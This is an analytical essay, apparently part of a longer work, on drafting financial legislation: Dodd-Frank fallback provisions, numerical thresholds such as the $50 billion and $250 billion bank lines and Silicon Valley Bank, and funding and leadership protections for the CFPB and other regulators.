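The bureau issued its ability-to-repay rule on January 10, eleven days before the deadline, and gave lenders a year to comply. The rule generally limited the borrower's debt payments to 43 percent of income and made the presumption conclusive for qualified mortgages at ordinary interest rates. Lenders also won higher limits on upfront charges for small loans. The Act capped these charges on a qualified mortgage at 3 percent, or $1,500 on a $50,000 loan, but let the bureau adjust the cap for smaller loans. According to *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026), the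 industry wanted no limit for them. The bureau refused but allowed $2,500 on a $50,000 loan.

Lipton reports that no lawsuits followed, and that mortgage trade groups later asked the Supreme Court to protect the rules in a case that threatened the bureau itself. He gives the fallback most of the credit. The bureau had other advantages, since it could act alone, had its own funding and inherited a proposal the Federal Reserve had published in 2011. But it could also act alone and had its own funding for section 1071, which had neither a deadline nor a fallback, and that rule took until 2023.

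The bureau also used an exemption to delay part of Title XIV. Some new mortgage disclosures were due to take effect on the same January date, but the bureau was redesigning all the forms and did not want lenders to change them twice. In November 2012 it temporarily exempted lenders from those disclosures, and the new forms did not become mandatory until October 2015. The reason was sensible, but an agency that wanted to defeat a fallback could use the same power. To prevent this, a drafter can limit how long any exemption lasts.

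### Who gains from delay

Suppose an agency's rule would cost a firm $10 million a year. If the statute has no fallback, each year of delay saves the firm $10 million, which pays for a lot of lobbying and litigation. If a statutory rule costing $25 million a year applies from the deadline until the agency acts, each further year of delay costs the firm $15 million more than the agency's rule would, so it has a reason to send the agency useful data and ask it to hurry.

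A fallback can also divide an industry. Some members of a trade association may be able to tolerate the statutory rule while others can't, so the association has to think harder before it sues. Lipton considers this protection against lawsuits more important today than the pressure on agencies to meet deadlines.

Lipton's contrasting example is Dodd-Frank's cap on the debit card fees that merchants pay to banks. Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees "reasonable and proportional" to the banks' costs but set no default cap that would apply without a rule. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase. A federal court in North Dakota vacated the rule in 2025, and the case went to appeal. He argues that if Congress had written a 10-cent cap into the Act, it would remain whatever happened to the rule.

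The contrast is slightly oversimplified. The Fed finished its rule within a year of enactment, and merchants who wanted a lower cap brought the lawsuits. Lipton also calls the cap essentially meaningless, although average fees fell by about half at the banks it covered. But the merchants' position supports his main point, because without a fallback they could win in court and end up with no cap.

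A fallback provision can help after a lawsuit only if its wording covers that case. A provision that applies if the agency "has not issued" a rule by a certain date may do nothing when a judge strikes the rule down two years later. One that applies whenever "no final rule is in effect" covers both a missed deadline and a rule struck down in court.

### How fallbacks fail

The most common complaint about fallbacks is that they produce rushed rules. The Congressional Research Service cites a case study in which a fallback made an agency work quickly, but the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions to junior staff and arguably left too little time for some scientific questions. The 1984 amendments set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA (Mastrodimos, 2023, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*). A court later made the agency reconsider some of the standards it had issued on the last day, although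 the EPA might have made the same mistake with more time.

A fallback can also be too harsh to be credible. In 2011 Congress asked a joint committee to agree on budget savings and provided that, if it failed, automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked would follow. When it did fail, Congress postponed the cuts by two months before letting them begin in March 2013. The danger is greater when the harm falls on the public. The REAL ID Act of 2005 barred federal agencies, starting in 2008, from accepting driver's licenses that fell short of its standards. Enforcing that date would have kept many travelers off their flights, so the government kept moving it. Sylvester (2024) cites an extension announced in December 2022, and airport enforcement began only in May 2025. Supporters of a bill to pause AI development until a new agency exists would have to consider the same risk.

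Congress can also make the fallback too mild. For the first two thirds of its waste list, the 1984 law had a milder fallback, the "soft hammer". If the EPA set no standard, a firm could keep burying the waste in a landfill that met minimum technical requirements, provided it certified that it had no practical alternative. The agency relied on this fallback, and its 1988 rule for the first third has a section on the soft-hammer requirements. Some firms may well have preferred the paperwork to paying for treatment. The total ban in May 1990 kept the arrangement temporary.

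Even a well-designed fallback guarantees only that there will be a rule. A hostile agency can replace the fallback with a weak rule. To prevent that, the statute can set a minimum standard that any replacement rule must meet.

### A test for severity

A fallback encourages industry to want a rule if its cost to firms, multiplied by the chance that it will really apply, is higher than the cost of the rule that the legislature expects. Using the same invented $10 million rule:

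- a ban costing $200 million, with a 3 percent chance of taking effect, has an expected cost of $6 million;
- a certain but mild requirement costing $4 million has an expected cost of $4 million;
- a strict requirement costing $25 million, with an 80 percent chance of taking effect, has an expected cost of $20 million.

Only the strict requirement gives the firm a reason to want the agency to issue its rule on time. The ban is fifty times as costly as the mild requirement but works barely better, because nobody expects the legislature to let it take effect.

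A drafter can't know these probabilities, but can imagine that the fallback has been in force for two years and ask whether covered firms would still be asking for a rule and whether legislators would have kept the fallback despite the complaints. Firms must also be able to comply from the statutory text alone, because the fallback applies when the agency hasn't issued a rule.

Section 956 could have had a fallback that passes this test. Until a joint rule took effect, Congress could have required the largest institutions to defer half of their top executives' incentive pay for three years, as regulators proposed in 2011. Banks would have disliked this and asked for something more flexible. Depositors and borrowers would hardly have noticed, so Congress would have had little reason to suspend it. When the Federal Reserve declined to join the other agencies in 2024, the deferral would have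 stayed in force.

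## Setting numerical thresholds

A statutory duty also needs a rule about who owes it. Dodd-Frank used two rules to determine which firms would face the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision. Section 165 set a $50 billion threshold for bank holding companies, while the Financial Stability Oversight Council could designate insurers and other non-banks one at a time. Designated firms were supposed to face much the same requirements as the banks, which allows an unusually direct comparison of a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment.

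### The $50 billion line and the 2018 law

Many economists think that complexity and links between firms make a failure dangerous, and that size is only a rough guide to either. But size is much easier to measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, a dollar figure can be a simple substitute if the large banks are usually the dangerous ones. The study also found no natural place to draw a line among the banks near $50 billion, because each was only a little larger than the next, so any number would have been partly arbitrary.

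Because the statute set the threshold at $50 billion, the Fed never had to prove that a particular bank was dangerous. Critics objected that the threshold covered regional banks whose business was ordinary loans and deposits, and that compliance probably took a larger share of their revenue than of JPMorgan's. Even Barney Frank, one of the Act's two namesakes, came to think $50 billion was too low. Coffee agreed, but suspected that Congress's next figure, $250 billion, was too high.

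There was also a case for a low threshold. If only a dozen very large banks face the strictest rules, investors may assume the government would rescue those banks, and so may lend to them too freely. A longer list that includes banks nobody expects the government to save is a weaker signal of rescue.

In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Senate passed it with 67 votes, 17 of them from the Democratic caucus. The table groups the 38 firms listed in the Congressional Research Service report *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* by how the law treated them.

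| Assets in September 2017 | Firms | Foreign-owned | Treatment after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $250 billion, or globally important | 13 | 2 | Still covered |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | 20 | 9 | Fed stress tests continue; the Fed decides on most other requirements |
| Under $100 billion | 5 | 1 | Exempt, except for the duty to have a risk committee |

The change was smaller for the foreign-owned firms. Their parents all had more than $250 billion in assets worldwide, and the law let the Fed decide how strictly to treat their American operations. Among American-owned banks, Congress released four outright (including CIT, which had already fallen just under $50 billion) and left eleven to the Fed's discretion.

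The Fed used that discretion in 2019. It moved most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets to a stress test every two years. It also exempted most of them from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed kept some capital planning, liquidity and reporting requirements for these banks, and created a stricter category starting at $700 billion.

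### Four designations

The council took until April 2012 to publish its criteria for designating non-banks. Under its first screen, it would look more closely only at firms with at least $50 billion in assets and one other sign of risk, such as heavy short-term borrowing. The council designated four firms in all, while the Congressional Research Service found 43 non-bank financial firms above $50 billion in 2016, including brokers, insurers and asset managers.

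| Firm | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, 6 to 3 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the firm had shrunk by more than half |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | MetLife won in court |

Congress required the council to review each designation every year but did not require it to reconsider firms it had passed over, so these reviews could only shorten the list.

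GE Capital's case makes it hard to count all four as failures. It sold most of its lending businesses and cut its short-term borrowing, partly to escape the designation, and was much less dangerous when the council released it. AIG had also shrunk a great deal since the crisis. Prudential had not, but the council released it after concluding that its failure would do less harm than previously thought.

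Even while the designations lasted, they had less effect than they appeared to. In December 2017 the Congressional Research Service noted that most of the requirements for non-banks designated by the council still had no rules to carry them out, as the Fed had not finished writing them.

The council has since changed its policy with each administration. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made designation a last resort. It would first try to deal with risky activities across a whole industry, and would designate a firm only after weighing costs and benefits and estimating how likely the firm was to get into trouble. In November 2023, under a Democratic administration, the council dropped those conditions. It does not appear to have designated any firm since. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, wrote that it should pay more attention to rules that hold back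 economic growth.

The numerical threshold proved more durable than designation. Section 165 has covered the largest banks continuously, and Congress had to pass a new law to release the smaller ones. Every designation ended within about five years, with the statute unchanged. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Fed already supervised the banks, while insurers had state regulators and could plausibly argue that they do not suffer runs as banks do. Still, designation made the council defend its judgment about one firm at a time, against an opponent with a lot of money at stake.

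### Silicon Valley Bank

In September 2017, SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, had just passed $50 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service noted that, under the rules of the time, the group would have entered the stricter regime after four consecutive quarters above that threshold. Congress raised the threshold before that happened, as the bank's chief executive had urged the Senate to do in 2015. By the end of 2022, the group had about $209 billion in assets. Because the Fed phased in its requirements for growing banks, SVB would not have taken its first Fed stress test until 2024.

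Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to ask for over $100 billion more, so regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review that named four causes. Managers failed to control the bank's risks, supervisors underestimated its problems, and they were then slow to make it fix the ones they found. The fourth cause was the Fed's response to the 2018 law, together with a shift toward less assertive supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* attributes the weaker standards to both the statute and the Fed's "internal policy choices". Stricter capital and liquidity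 requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage from the review quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Fed staff estimated that under the older liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short by February.

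Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now its vice chair for supervision, wanted an outside investigation and complained that the Fed's internal reviews had not reached "entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported that in March 2026 she announced that the Fed had hired a firm to investigate, and said that supervision and bank management had caused Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

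The firm, Starling Advisory Group, delivered its initial findings that September. Supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and neither the 2018 framework nor orders from the previous vice chair caused them to delay, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Starling blamed unclear authority and a long-standing culture in which staff were afraid to act unless they were certain. In October, Bowman added that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings against the bank since 2019, none of which addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*.

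Neither review came from a neutral party. Michael Barr, who oversaw the first, wanted tougher rules for banks of this size, and Bowman, who commissioned the second, is relaxing them. But the reviews conflict less than they seem to. Starling's finding is about why examiners were slow. A liquidity ratio applies even when examiners are too timid to act, so their timidity is a reason to value fixed requirements more.

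The doubters have a stronger case on the requirements themselves. The Fed's stress scenarios in those years mostly assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier test might well have missed SVB's main problem. No ordinary liquidity rule is designed to handle customers trying to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The older rules might have pushed SVB to repair its finances in 2022, but they would hardly have stopped the run once it began.

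The rescue of SVB's depositors is stronger evidence against the $250 billion line than the bank's failure. The government justified rescuing depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets, by saying the failures threatened the whole financial system. Five years earlier, Congress had assumed that banks of that size usually didn't pose such a threat. In 2023 the agencies used the discretion the 2018 law gave them to propose stricter capital rules for banks above $100 billion, but they never finalized the rules.

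### Staying under the line or jumping over it

Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). Suppose the cost is $30 million and a bank earns 1 percent a year on its assets. At $99 billion it earns $990 million. At $101 billion it would earn $1,010 million before the new costs but only $980 million after them. It would have to reach $102 billion to earn $990 million again. Such a bank does best to stay at $99 billion or to buy another bank that takes it well past the threshold.

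Economists have found the first kind of behavior. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), Bouwman, Hu and Johnson compared banks near the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds with other banks before and after the Act. Those just below the thresholds grew more slowly afterward. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao used the same behavior to estimate the cost of the rules. If a threshold is expensive to cross, more banks than expected will stay just below it and fewer will be just above. The size of this distortion shows how much profit banks will give up to avoid the rules. The estimated costs were substantial, but much lower than those banks had reported.

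New York Community Bancorp tried both strategies. For years it kept its assets close to $50 billion. In 2015 it agreed to buy Astoria Financial, which would have taken it to about $64 billion, but the banks called off the deal a year later, still without regulators' approval. After Congress raised the threshold, New York Community bought Flagstar in 2022 and much of the failed Signature Bank in 2023, and passed $100 billion. In January 2024 it reported a surprise loss and cut its dividend, partly to build the capital and liquidity expected of a bank in its new category. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day.

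The effect on mergers in general is less clear. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, and lawyers and executives told Reuters that the thresholds were holding deals back. But in the example above, a merger that added even $5 billion in assets would more than cover the $30 million. A threshold would block large mergers only if the extra capital and liquidity cost far more than the compliance staff, or if banks expected regulators to refuse the deals anyway.

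Banks can also avoid a threshold by changing their legal form. Section 165 covers bank holding companies, so a bank without one was outside it at any size. Signature had no holding company, and neither did First Republic, which failed in May 2023 with over $200 billion in assets. Zions, a Utah bank, abolished its holding company in 2018. It fell under the "Hotel California" provision because it had taken federal rescue money, but the oversight council released it from the provision.

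### Drift and indexing

A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter every year without anyone voting to change it. If banks grow along with the economy at 5 percent a year, a bank with $80 billion in assets passes $100 billion in under five years without growing relative to its rivals. After fourteen years, the threshold covers banks about half the relative size of the smallest it originally covered.

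This process, called drift, weakens a law politically. Each bank that crosses the threshold gains a reason to lobby against it and a good argument for doing so. Supporters have to defend a figure they might no longer choose. Once Congress agrees to correct the number, it can also rewrite every provision tied to it.

Economic growth and inflation explain little of the 2018 increase, however. The $50 billion threshold would have reached about $69 billion by then if Congress had tied it to the size of the economy, or about $58 billion if Congress had tied it to consumer prices. Congress raised it to $250 billion, so most of the increase was a decision to regulate fewer banks. Indexing would not have prevented that decision, but it would have left banks without one of their better arguments for it.

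Indexing thresholds to inflation has become popular in the last two years. In November 2025 the FDIC raised several of its thresholds and indexed them, including the size at which a bank needs an independent audit, which went from $500 million to $1 billion. In June 2026 the agency proposed raising the line between small and large banks, which it uses to calculate their insurance premiums, from $10 billion to $30 billion and adjusting it for inflation every four years. Its staff expected 76 banks to move into the small category, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). The $10 billion figure dates from 2006, and prices have risen by roughly two-thirds since then, so inflation alone would have raised it to about $16 billion or $17 billion, and the rest of the proposed increase is a change in policy.

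The Fed is planning something similar. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) reported that two bank trade groups asked the Fed in June to update its thresholds for growth and inflation since 2019 and to index them automatically in future. An update could ease requirements for six banks, with American Express and Deutsche Bank's American arm among the biggest beneficiaries (Walker, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, 2026). By September, unnamed people who knew of the plan had told Reuters that the $700 billion threshold might rise to about $960 billion and that some of the requirements that start at $100 billion might start at about $150 billion. Those figures imply growth of 37 percent and 50 percent over the same period, so a single index could not have produced both unless the results were heavily rounded.

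On October 6, Bowman confirmed that the Fed's Board would consider proposals later in the year to update fixed-dollar thresholds and then adjust them every five years. She also questioned whether $10 billion was still a sensible limit for a community bank, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

The Fed can't change every threshold. Congress set the $100 billion threshold for stress tests and the $250 billion threshold for stricter standards, so changing them requires a new law. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was preparing an indexing bill in September, according to Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*. Democrats object that Congress already weakened the rules in 2018. Their objection is reasonable, because indexing a threshold that is too generous keeps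 it too generous.

### Choosing the number and who may move it

Small differences in what a statute measures can change whom it covers. About 130 banks had to file living wills under section 165 because that requirement counted foreign banks' worldwide assets. Only 39 were subject to the Fed's stress tests, or soon would be, because the tests counted assets in the United States. A drafter can prevent the holding-company problem by applying the threshold to a whole corporate group, however its owners organize it.

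Regulators already use a more refined measure for the world's most important banks, a score built from twelve indicators of size, complexity and links to other firms. It captures more of the danger, but somebody still has to pick the score that counts as too high, and outsiders can't easily check it. A simpler improvement is to add a second trigger aimed at the specific danger. A limit on uninsured deposits, for instance, would have singled out SVB at a much smaller size. (Laws that define frontier models by training compute have a similar difficulty, since compute is easy to count but only loosely related to what a model can do.)

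Legislators will probably set the threshold too low or too high. A threshold that is too low is more likely to be corrected, because the firms it wrongly covers will complain until someone raises it. Nobody is likely to notice one that is too high until a firm below it fails, and even then it may not change; Congress has not lowered the $250 billion threshold since 2023. This difference is a reason to start somewhat low, provided the burden on firms near the threshold is light. Phasing in requirements between, say, $80 billion and $120 billion would also give banks less reason to stop growing at $99 billion.

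The statute should specify any index used to adjust a threshold, including its measure and a fixed schedule, so that each adjustment requires only arithmetic, not a new negotiation. A threshold written as a share of a total needs no index. Dodd-Frank, for example, bars financial firms from merging if the combined firm would hold more than 10 percent of the industry's liabilities.

A statute can also let regulators move the threshold between adjustments. The original section 165 let the Fed raise it for some requirements if the oversight council recommended this, which the council never did. The 2018 law instead let the Fed extend requirements down to banks with $100 billion in assets. This was a useful safeguard only if the Fed acted, because banks in that range were otherwise exempt from most requirements. Officials have personal reasons not to act. In an article on the lessons of SVB (Seru,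 in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*), the economist Amit Seru points out that a supervisor who intervenes and turns out to be wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers, while one who waits may see the problem go away.

The opposite default seems safer for a reform that a powerful industry dislikes. The statute would cover every firm above the lower threshold and let the regulator exempt one only by publishing its reasons, with each exemption expiring after two or three years. The regulator could still exempt firms that pose little danger. If it were hostile to the reform, it could exempt many more, but it would have to defend each exemption in public and renew it before it expired, or the firm's duties would return automatically. The drawbacks are that harmless firms would face more paperwork and some will hire lobbyists to get their exemptions renewed.

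## Funding the regulator and protecting its leadership

A statute can cover the right firms and still achieve little if the regulator can't pay its examiners or its head doesn't want examinations done. Dodd-Frank's drafters tried to prevent both problems at the consumer bureau by giving it funding that didn't need a yearly vote in Congress, and a director whom the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020. The funding survived hostile majorities in Congress until 2025, when Congress cut it by nearly half. The funding arrangement also didn't protect the bureau when its own acting director stopped requesting money.

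### Four ways to pay a regulator

| Method | Example | Who sets the amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | SEC, CFTC | Congress, every year | Opponents can hold the budget down without repealing anything |
| Fees on industry | OCC, FDIC | Usually the agency | The agency depends on the firms it supervises |
| Share of another body's income | Consumer bureau | The director, up to a cap | The money depends on the director's request and the other body's accounts |
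| Standing appropriation | Prevention and Public Health Fund | The original statute | Later Congresses can spend the money on something else |

Fees insulate an agency only if it can spend them without a legislative vote. The SEC collects fees on securities trades that roughly cover its budget, but Congress still decides each year how much it can spend. The Senate's version of Dodd-Frank would have let the SEC keep and spend its fees. The final Act gave it only a reserve fund capped at $100 million.

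Fees can also make a regulator too eager to please the firms it supervises. The former Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from its lenders, and a lender that changed its charter paid a different regulator instead. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved from the OCC to the thrift office in 2007, shortly before its loans went bad. A drafter can avoid this problem by making every covered firm pay the same regulator.

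Under a standing appropriation, the Treasury pays out a sum set by law every year until Congress changes that law. The 2010 health reform created one for public health programs, which was due to reach $2 billion a year. In 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the later payments to help cover the cost of another bill. No powerful industry opposed the fund, but it was an easy source of money for other legislation.

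### The consumer bureau's formula

Congress funded the bureau with a share of the Federal Reserve's income. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Funding; Penalties and Fines* sets out how the money is transferred.

1. The calculation starts from the Fed's total operating expenses in 2009, about $4.98 billion. That figure never changes, so the Fed can't shrink the bureau by trimming its own budget.
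2. The bureau's yearly maximum was 10 percent of those expenses in fiscal 2011, 11 percent in 2012 and 12 percent from 2013. Twelve percent came to about $598 million.
3. The maximum rises each year with the cost of employing state and local government workers. By fiscal 2025 it had reached about $823 million.
4. Each quarter, the director determines how much the bureau reasonably needs, taking into account what it has left.
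5. The Fed's Board "shall transfer" that amount from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". The bureau can keep whatever it doesn't spend.

The statute also bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the money and makes clear that the director needs no approval from the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

If the maximum proved too low, the director could report this to Congress and the president, and the Act authorized up to $200 million a year in ordinary appropriations through fiscal 2014.

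### Holding off Congress

In May 2011, before the bureau had opened, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the director with a board and funded the bureau through yearly appropriations. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during a disputed recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

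In 2014 the House voted 232 to 182 to fund the bureau through yearly appropriations. It did so again in 2017, by 233 to 186, as part of a much larger bill to undo Dodd-Frank. Neither bill reached a vote in the Senate, where opponents could have filibustered either one. The 2018 law that raised the $50 billion threshold did not change the bureau's funding.

Payday lenders then challenged the funding in court. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law", and the lenders argued that a permanent, self-adjusting draw on the Fed did not qualify. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed it by 7 votes to 2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. The Constitution does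 not require a yearly vote or an exact sum.

Congress finally cut the bureau's money in July 2025, through a budget law that passed the Senate 51 to 50. It used reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that prevents a filibuster. The House had wanted a maximum of 5 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee proposed zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that reconciliation did not allow this, and they settled on 6.5 percent. For fiscal 2025 the maximum fell to

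$823 million × 6.5 ÷ 12 ≈ $446 million.

A funding formula is therefore easier to cut than most of the statute around it. A bare majority of the Senate could lower the bureau's funding percentage through reconciliation because the percentage was a budget number. The Senate could not have used the same procedure to repeal, for example, the bureau's power to write rules, because reconciliation excludes changes whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

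Both parties have since proposed further changes. *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill in June 2026 to restore and secure the bureau's funding. That September, the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill that would put the bureau on yearly appropriations and end its right to keep unspent money. Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill* notes that the bill would also raise the size at which the bureau supervises a bank from $10 billion to $30 billion. Neither bill appears to have become law.

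### A director who did not ask

The fourth step of the formula depends on the director wanting the bureau to have money. In January 2018, Mick Mulvaney, an acting director who had long opposed the bureau, requested no money for the coming quarter. The bureau had $177 million in reserve and could pay its bills, so the request did little harm, but it exposed the gap in the law. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022 and did not close the gap, though a filibuster might have stopped them.

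Russell Vought, who became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025, told the Fed that the bureau needed no new money because its balance of about $712 million was already excessive. The statute had freed the bureau from needing the approval of the director of the Office of Management and Budget, but Vought held both positions.

As the balance ran down, he relied on a legal theory about the words "combined earnings", which could be read as revenue or as profit. Nobody had needed to decide which, because the Fed had made a profit every year from its early days until 2022. Then interest rates rose, and the Fed began paying more interest on banks' deposits than it earned on its bonds. In 2024 it took in roughly $159 billion in interest and paid out roughly $227 billion. If "earnings" means profit, no money was available for the bureau, even though its entire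 budget was about half a percent of the Fed's revenue.

Five days after the Supreme Court upheld the funding, Hal Scott, a retired Harvard law professor, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that "earnings" means profits. Companies that the bureau was suing soon repeated the argument in court, and the bureau opposed them. By late 2025 the bureau had reversed its position. On November 7, at Vought's request, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), which concluded that earnings are profits and that the bureau should ask Congress for an appropriation instead. The department told the courts that the bureau would run out of money in early 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Signals CFPB Funding May Lapse in Early 2026* (2025).

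Both readings have some support. Several dictionaries define earnings as what remains after expenses, and the companies pointed out that Dodd-Frank uses "revenues" elsewhere, where Congress meant revenues. In favor of the other reading, the Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" where Congress wanted expenses deducted. The bureau had also warned in 2024 that a profit test would be hard to operate, because the bureau draws money quarterly while the Fed's regional banks send their surplus to the Treasury every week.

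The opinion's calculation is also awkward because it subtracts the Fed's interest costs but not its salaries, buildings or other expenses. The result is neither revenue nor what most accountants would call profit. The revenue reading seems better overall, mainly because Congress was trying to create steady funding, and a profit test would make that funding depend on interest rates.

Three federal trial judges have reached the same conclusion. Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington ruled on December 30, 2025, and her earlier order required the bureau to keep operating. On January 9, Vought requested $145 million for the quarter, just over half of what the bureau used to need, according to The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026). A California judge agreed with Jackson in March, as did Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon on September 25, in a case brought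 by twenty-two states and the District of Columbia.

Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes Aiken's ruling as the first to find that Vought's refusal of funding violated the Constitution as well as administrative law. She held that by declining money Congress had provided, he had tried to exercise Congress's own power over spending.

Kaplinsky (2026) argued in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* that the revenue reading in these rulings misapplies the Fed's accounting rules and raises a new constitutional problem over appropriations. The government has not tested that view on appeal, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. In *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed*, Kaplinsky (2026) guessed that the government did not appeal because the Fed had probably returned to profit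 by the end of 2025, which left little to gain. Without an appeal, no appeals court has decided what "combined earnings" means.

### What the money bought

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026) slightly overstates the ruling in its title. Aiken held that the acting director must request the amount he determines to be reasonably necessary, and that the Fed must pay it. She named no figure and, with the fiscal year almost over, issued no order about that year's funding. A future director who asks for very little would have to persuade a court that the sum is an honest estimate, but nobody knows how small a request a court would accept.

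The bureau's staff kept their jobs because of court orders. The bureau had about 1,700 employees at the start of 2025, and that April its leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of them. The employees' union had already sued, and Jackson had ordered the bureau to keep performing its statutory duties. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld her order in June 2026 and blocked a plan to fire nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). By September the administration had paused its plans so that the president's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could decide whether to pursue them (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

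The bureau had money and people, but it did far less enforcement and supervision. In the year to June 2026 it began one public enforcement action and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. Money Talks News' *Trump's CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions* reported that it also closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions and cut scheduled examinations roughly in half. The bureau's leaders defend the change as a return to cases with identifiable victims and clear legal authority. Some of the cases may have deserved to be closed, but it is hard to believe that only one new case in a year merited public enforcement.

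A drafter could still fix the weak step in the formula by requiring the Fed to transfer a quarter of the maximum on the first day of each quarter, without any request. A director who wanted less would have to return the money and publish the reasons. The statute should also define the source, for example as "gross revenue before any expense". With this wording, Vought could not have let the bureau run out of money by doing nothing, though it would not have made him open investigations.

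### The SEC, the CFTC and the Office of Financial Research

Dodd-Frank gave other regulators large new tasks without giving them funding like the bureau's. The table compares them with the bureau, using rounded figures for fiscal years.

| Regulator | Source of money | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer bureau | Federal Reserve | Maximum of $548 million in 2012 and $785 million in 2024 | 1,700 in early 2025 |
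| SEC | Yearly appropriation, offset by fees | $1.32 billion in 2012, $2.15 billion in 2024 | 5,000 in 2024, 4,200 by mid-2025 |
| CFTC | Yearly appropriation | $205 million in 2012, $365 million in 2024 | 700 in 2024 |
| Office of Financial Research | Assessments on large financial firms | $100 million in 2017, $76 million planned for 2018 | 200 in 2017, fewer than 140 planned for 2018 |

Judging by these budgets, a yearly funding vote is less dangerous than reformers usually assume. From 2012 to 2024 the CFTC's budget grew by 78 percent and the SEC's by 63 percent, while the bureau's maximum grew by 43 percent. But the CFTC began from a very low base. For 2012 the president requested $308 million to help it regulate the swaps market, and Congress gave it $205 million. Its budget also stayed at about $250 million from 2015 to 2018. Insulated funding gave the bureau a predictable budget,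 which matters when an agency is hiring examiners or litigating a five-year case.

The SEC's staff fell by about 800 between 2024 and mid-2025, although Congress had not cut its budget. Many left through buyouts and early retirement as the new administration reduced the federal workforce. The executive could shrink an agency that Congress funds each year much as it could shrink the bureau.

The Office of Financial Research is a clearer example of this. Dodd-Frank created it inside the Treasury to collect data on risks across the financial system and conduct research for the oversight council. Assessments on large financial firms fund the office. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Funding* puts this money in a separate fund and classifies it as non-government money, much as the Act does for the bureau. Congress therefore had no yearly vote in which to cut the office's funding.

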